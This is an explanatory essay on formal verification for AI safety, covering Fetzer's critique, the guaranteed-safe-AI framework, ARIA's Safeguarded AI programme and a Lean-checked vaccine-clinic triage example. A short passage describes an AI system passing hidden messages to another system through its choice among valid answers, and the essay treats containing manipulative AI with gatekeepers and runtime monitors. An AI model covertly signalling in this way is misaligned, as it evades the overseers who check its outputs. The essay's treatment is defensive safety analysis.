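Steve Omohundro, who has proposed provably safe AI systems with the physicist Max Tegmark, responds to the halting problem by arguing that engineers do not need to verify software in general, because they can design their own systems to be verifiable. He makes this argument in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay in which Andrew Dickson doubts such plans. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) take a similar position in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard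 of behaviour, and propose building models only from operations already proved to meet it. An overseer can apply the same approach to self-modification by requiring a new proof before each change takes effect.

Requiring a proof with each program avoids the problem posed by Rice's theorem, but Gumbau Mezquita argues that proof-carrying code and similar measures each sacrifice generality, speed or exactness. An overseer who accepts only programs with proofs will reject many correct ones because nobody has proved them correct. In Ganguly and colleagues' tests, even Fable 5 failed to prove most claims about a program's explicit contract. Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem also implies that some correct programs have no proof at all in a given formal system. Most existing software was not designed for verification, so people would have to rewrite it or keep running it without proofs. Omohundro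 expects the transition to be difficult, with older systems open to attack.

A proof also excludes only the harms that somebody has specified. Another commenter on Dickson's essay, who strongly supports proof-carrying code, contrasts two examples. A proof can establish that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But to prove that no sequence of the program's ordinary requests to a database server on the internet will trigger an undiscovered bug, one would need an exact description of that server, including the bug, and of every other system the program might reach.

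### Fetzer's argument

A valid proof with a good specification still leaves a gap between the program on paper and the computer that runs it. The philosopher James Fetzer made this the basis of an attack on the whole field in *Program verification* (1988). His argument has three steps:

1. Deductive proof gives certainty only about abstract things, such as algorithms, whose properties follow from their definitions.
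2. A running program is part of a physical system, and people can learn how physical systems behave only from experience, which never gives certainty.
3. Therefore no proof can guarantee what a running program will do.

For example, the theorem `sort_correct` is about abstract lists of numbers. Computers store 70 as 1000110 in binary, and if a faulty memory chip changes the first digit to 0, the number becomes 6. The clinic's list then reads `[34, 52, 6]`, which is out of order even though the theorem is still true.

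In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, ten verification researchers called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and denied that their field had ever promised certainty about hardware (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). Fetzer replied that he had found the promise in published work by Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, two founders of the field. He also denied calling verification useless. He objected to people pursuing it in the false belief that it can guarantee a program's performance. Both sides accepted that a proof cannot give certainty about a physical machine.

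In 1989, the logician Jon Barwise reviewed a dispute over how much this limit matters. His paper, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, describes a reply by Bevier, Smith and Young, who argued that verification can extend down to a computer's logic gates. They argued that real gates follow their mathematical descriptions so closely that little uncertainty remains, and that anyone who rejects that link would have to reject physics as well. Barwise largely agreed, arguing that engineers have unusually good models of computers because they build them and know how they work.

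He saw a larger gap where a program meets its users. Proving that a whole system does its job would also require a model of its surroundings, including what users believe, want and are physically able to do. He thought modelling the computer was easy by comparison. Many faults in released programs arose because the program did what its designers intended in a situation they had not foreseen, not because of a programming error.

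In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) considers Fetzer's argument valid only against someone who thinks that verification makes testing unnecessary. Gerwin Klein, who works on the verified seL4 kernel, told Paulson that his team still tests the proof's assumptions, the kernel's speed, its unverified configurations and whether its interface does what people intended. Paulson also mentions a study that found bugs in the unverified parts of CompCert, a verified compiler. On the evidence he cites, testing does not find bugs in the verified code itself. Both bugs in the lean-zip experiment were also outside the proofs.

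Fetzer is right that a proof about a program cannot guarantee what the physical machine running it will do, but this is no reason for an overseer to prefer natural-language reasoning. A language model that judges a written argument also runs on physical hardware, and nobody has a proof of what the model will do even if the hardware works perfectly.

### World model, specification and verifier

Barwise's larger gap is harder to ignore when an AI system acts in the physical world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that the proof also cover the relevant part of the world. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers may miss a failure or an adversary may find one first. They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering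 theory later cut the rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

Their design has three components. Suppose the clinic uses an AI system to control the refrigerator where it keeps its vaccine:

| Component | What it does | For the refrigerator |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings | How fast the temperature can rise and fall |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | The temperature stays between 2 and 8 °C |
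| Verifier | Provides checkable evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model | A proof, or an upper bound on the probability of failure |

The staff are the hardest part to model, because nobody can predict when they will open the door. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people nondeterministically. The model includes everything people might do, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe in every case.

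Suppose that an open door warms the refrigerator by at most half a degree a minute and closes itself after four minutes. Once shut, it stays locked until the temperature is back to 5 °C or below, and the refrigerator never warms up while the door is shut. If the temperature starts no higher than 5 °C, its maximum is

5 + 4 × 0.5 = 7 °C

This holds however often the staff want a dose. The model doesn't have to describe how they behave, because the lock and the self-closing door limit what they can do. The drawback is that a nurse may sometimes have to wait.

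The result depends on every number in the model. If the room is so hot that the open refrigerator warms by a full degree a minute, it can reach 9 °C. A power cut would break the assumption that it stays cold while shut. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the guarantee to reflect doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a property that somebody has proved for *n* steps should hold in the real world with probability at least

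(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For an hourly error probability of 0.1 percent, this gives about 85 percent over a week but less than 0.02 percent over a year. The proof therefore provides almost no assurance over a year. This does not make it almost certain that the refrigerator will fail, because a wrong model need not lead to harm.

### Critics and defenders

Dickson argues that this approach will not produce strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. His main example is the Perseverance rover. Engineers used formal verification to check that bugs would not make the lander's software fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely on Mars. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes around 20 percent of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80 percent of the risk.

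Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to bound the risk that a machine for making DNA produces something harmful. Dickson replies that the only precise way to predict a new virus's effects would be to simulate it inside a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a good model, researchers would need detailed measurements of a body to start the simulation. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares asking for this to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

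A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that he has replaced the proposal with a harder one. Tegmark and Omohundro gave the example of proving that a machine cannot make certain pathogens, which is much narrower than proving that it can never make anything harmful.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the paper's co-authors, mainly argues that a model can be useful without being precise, as long as it errs on the safe side. Researchers call this sound overapproximation, meaning that the model allows for everything that could really happen, and perhaps for much that could not. The refrigerator's model is one example. For a virus, the co-author suggests comparing each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, it cannot infect anyone, so there is no need to simulate a human body. The co-author accepts that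 this test would also block some helpful gene therapies.

The defenders also propose a runtime monitor, software that compares events with the model's predictions while the system runs. If the refrigerator warms faster than the model allows, the monitor can hand control to a simpler backup and alert the staff. This reduces the harm from a wrong model if the monitor detects the mismatch in time and the backup works.

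Dickson's remaining objection is about connecting a proof to a particular object. Even with a flawless proof about a DNA machine, a buyer has to know that the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. The reply proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which could establish where a machine came from and whether anyone has altered it. But as the co-author says, people would still have to trust the hardware.

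The two sides agree most about human behaviour. The co-author does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. The approach is also poorly suited to problems whose outcome depends on what particular individuals do, rather than on averages over many people. It works better for electrical grids, supply chains and critical software.

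But the same reply presents the approach as a way to contain AI systems that may be able to manipulate people. One commenter asks how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Listing everything a person might do works for a refrigerator door, because the lock holds whatever the person does. With persuasive text, the harm may be the reader's own decision, and no message could be approved under a model that allows every possible reaction. The commenter also asks what share of economically valuable work would remain if people restricted such systems to tasks with formally verifiable answers, but nobody in the exchange gives a figure.

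### ARIA's programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas, the *Safeguarded AI* programme, has moved towards software. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began the £59 million programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the paper's first author. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. The programme's designers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

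In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a phase that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI models for the work. It explained in an interview that ordinary commercial models seemed likely to acquire most of the necessary abilities soon (ARIA, 2025). The programme moved the £18 million for that phase into tools for modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

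Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, and Dalrymple has become an adviser. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. By December 2026 it was spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. One aim is to protect code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

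ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure to model the physical world, so they do not prove Dickson right. Existing projects on physical systems, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, will finish, and energy grids and medical devices remain longer-term targets. But new funding is going to the area where even the critics expect formal methods to work. Ammann also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to inspect.

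### Tasks without a specification

For some tasks, nobody can write a complete specification. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on almost anything about the person who receives it, so a precise rule would need a very detailed world model. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read a model's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

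A program can count the words in an essay and check that each quotation appears in the source, but it cannot test by fixed rules whether the argument is original or the tone is right. Two good teachers may give the same essay different marks.

Tasks of this kind also leave room for hidden messages, because an AI system that can choose among several valid answers could use the choice to pass information to another system. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI propose requiring a proof that the answer is both correct and unique, so that the system can only give that answer or decline. This is possible for the clinic's program, because a list of ages has only one sorted order. But a reassuring letter can be written in countless ways, and no one could prove that any one version is the only correct one.

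In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), Zayne Sprague, Fangcong Yin and colleagues analysed results from more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. They found that writing out reasoning steps helped mainly with mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, it made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Where the steps did help, much of the gain came from more accurate calculation, and handing the calculations to a solver worked better still.

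Those models are now old, and the study measured accuracy, not ease of oversight. But its results suggest that programs help most where the work already consists of exact operations. More recent work shows that a single task can require both exact operations and judgment. When Somov and colleagues had models grade chemistry answers in 2026, a tool could add up the checklist exactly, but a model still had to decide whether the student had met each item.

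### When a program calls a learned model

A developer can always put a task into a program by leaving the difficult part to a language model. Chain of Code, which Chengshu Li, Jacky Liang and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this deliberately. In their example, a program counts the sarcastic remarks in an essay. An interpreter can run the loop and keep the count, but nobody can write reliable rules for the function `detect_sarcasm`. When the interpreter reaches a line it cannot execute, the language model supplies the result and the interpreter continues. This method answered 84 percent of a collection of difficult reasoning tasks correctly, about 12 points more than a written chain of reasoning. Combining code with a language model can therefore make a system more accurate, but it does not make the model's part checkable.

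Now suppose the clinic wants to sort messages from patients after their injections:

```python
def triage(message: str) -> str:
    if is_urgent(message):
        return "call a doctor now"
    return "book an appointment"
```

One patient writes, "My arm is sore and my lips feel thick since the jab." Swollen lips can be a sign of a dangerous allergic reaction, but a keyword search for "swollen" or "allergic" would miss this message. The clinic's `is_urgent` function therefore sends the message to a language model, which answers true or false.

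Lean can check the program around that answer:

```lean
inductive Action where
  | book
  | callDoctor

def triage (urgent : String → Bool) (message : String) : Action :=
  if urgent message then .callDoctor else .book

theorem urgent_reaches_doctor (urgent : String → Bool) (message : String)
    (h : urgent message = true) : triage urgent message = .callDoctor := by
  simp [triage, h]
```

The theorem establishes that the program tells the patient to call a doctor whenever the model marks a message as urgent. It does not establish that the model marks the right messages, because the proof works for every possible function `urgent`, including one that always returns false. With that function, the program would tell the patient with swollen lips to book an appointment, and the theorem would still be true.

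Putting the judgement in a formal specification has the same effect. Dalrymple and colleagues describe specifications that use logic to link concepts a neural network has learned to recognise. The clinic's specification could require that every urgent message reaches a doctor, with a network classifying which messages are urgent. A verifier could then confirm that the program follows the network's classifications, but the network might still misclassify a patient's message.

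The program still helps an overseer because it confines the judgement to a single line, records each answer and ensures that no later step overrides it. Reviewers can sample messages and compare the model's answers with a doctor's. A long written assessment may spread the same judgement over several paragraphs, and a reader then has to work out which sentence determined the outcome.

Developers can also prove properties that hold even when the model is wrong. The clinic could require the program to put every message in a nurse's queue within an hour, whatever `is_urgent` returns. The proof would allow for any output from the language model, just as the refrigerator's world model allows for anything the staff might do. But it would cover only the queue, not the nurse's decision, and the clinic would give up much of the time it hoped to save.

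Splitting the judgement into narrower questions sometimes helps. The program could use separate questions about swelling, breathing and fainting, and a doctor could check each answer more easily than a single verdict on urgency. But somebody has to choose the questions, and the program will miss a dangerous symptom that none of them covers. More questions also mean more chances for error. If a correct result needs five correct answers, and each is independently right 98 percent of the time, all five will be right only about 90 percent of the time.

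The clinic has to rely on testing for the model's own answers. Suppose doctors collect 300 urgent messages and the model recognises all of them. A model that misses 1 percent of urgent messages would pass this test with probability 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 percent, so the clinic can be fairly confident that the true miss rate is below 1 percent. This holds only if future messages resemble the ones in the test. If the clinic begins to use a different vaccine, the theorem about `triage` will still hold, but the doctors will have to test the model again.
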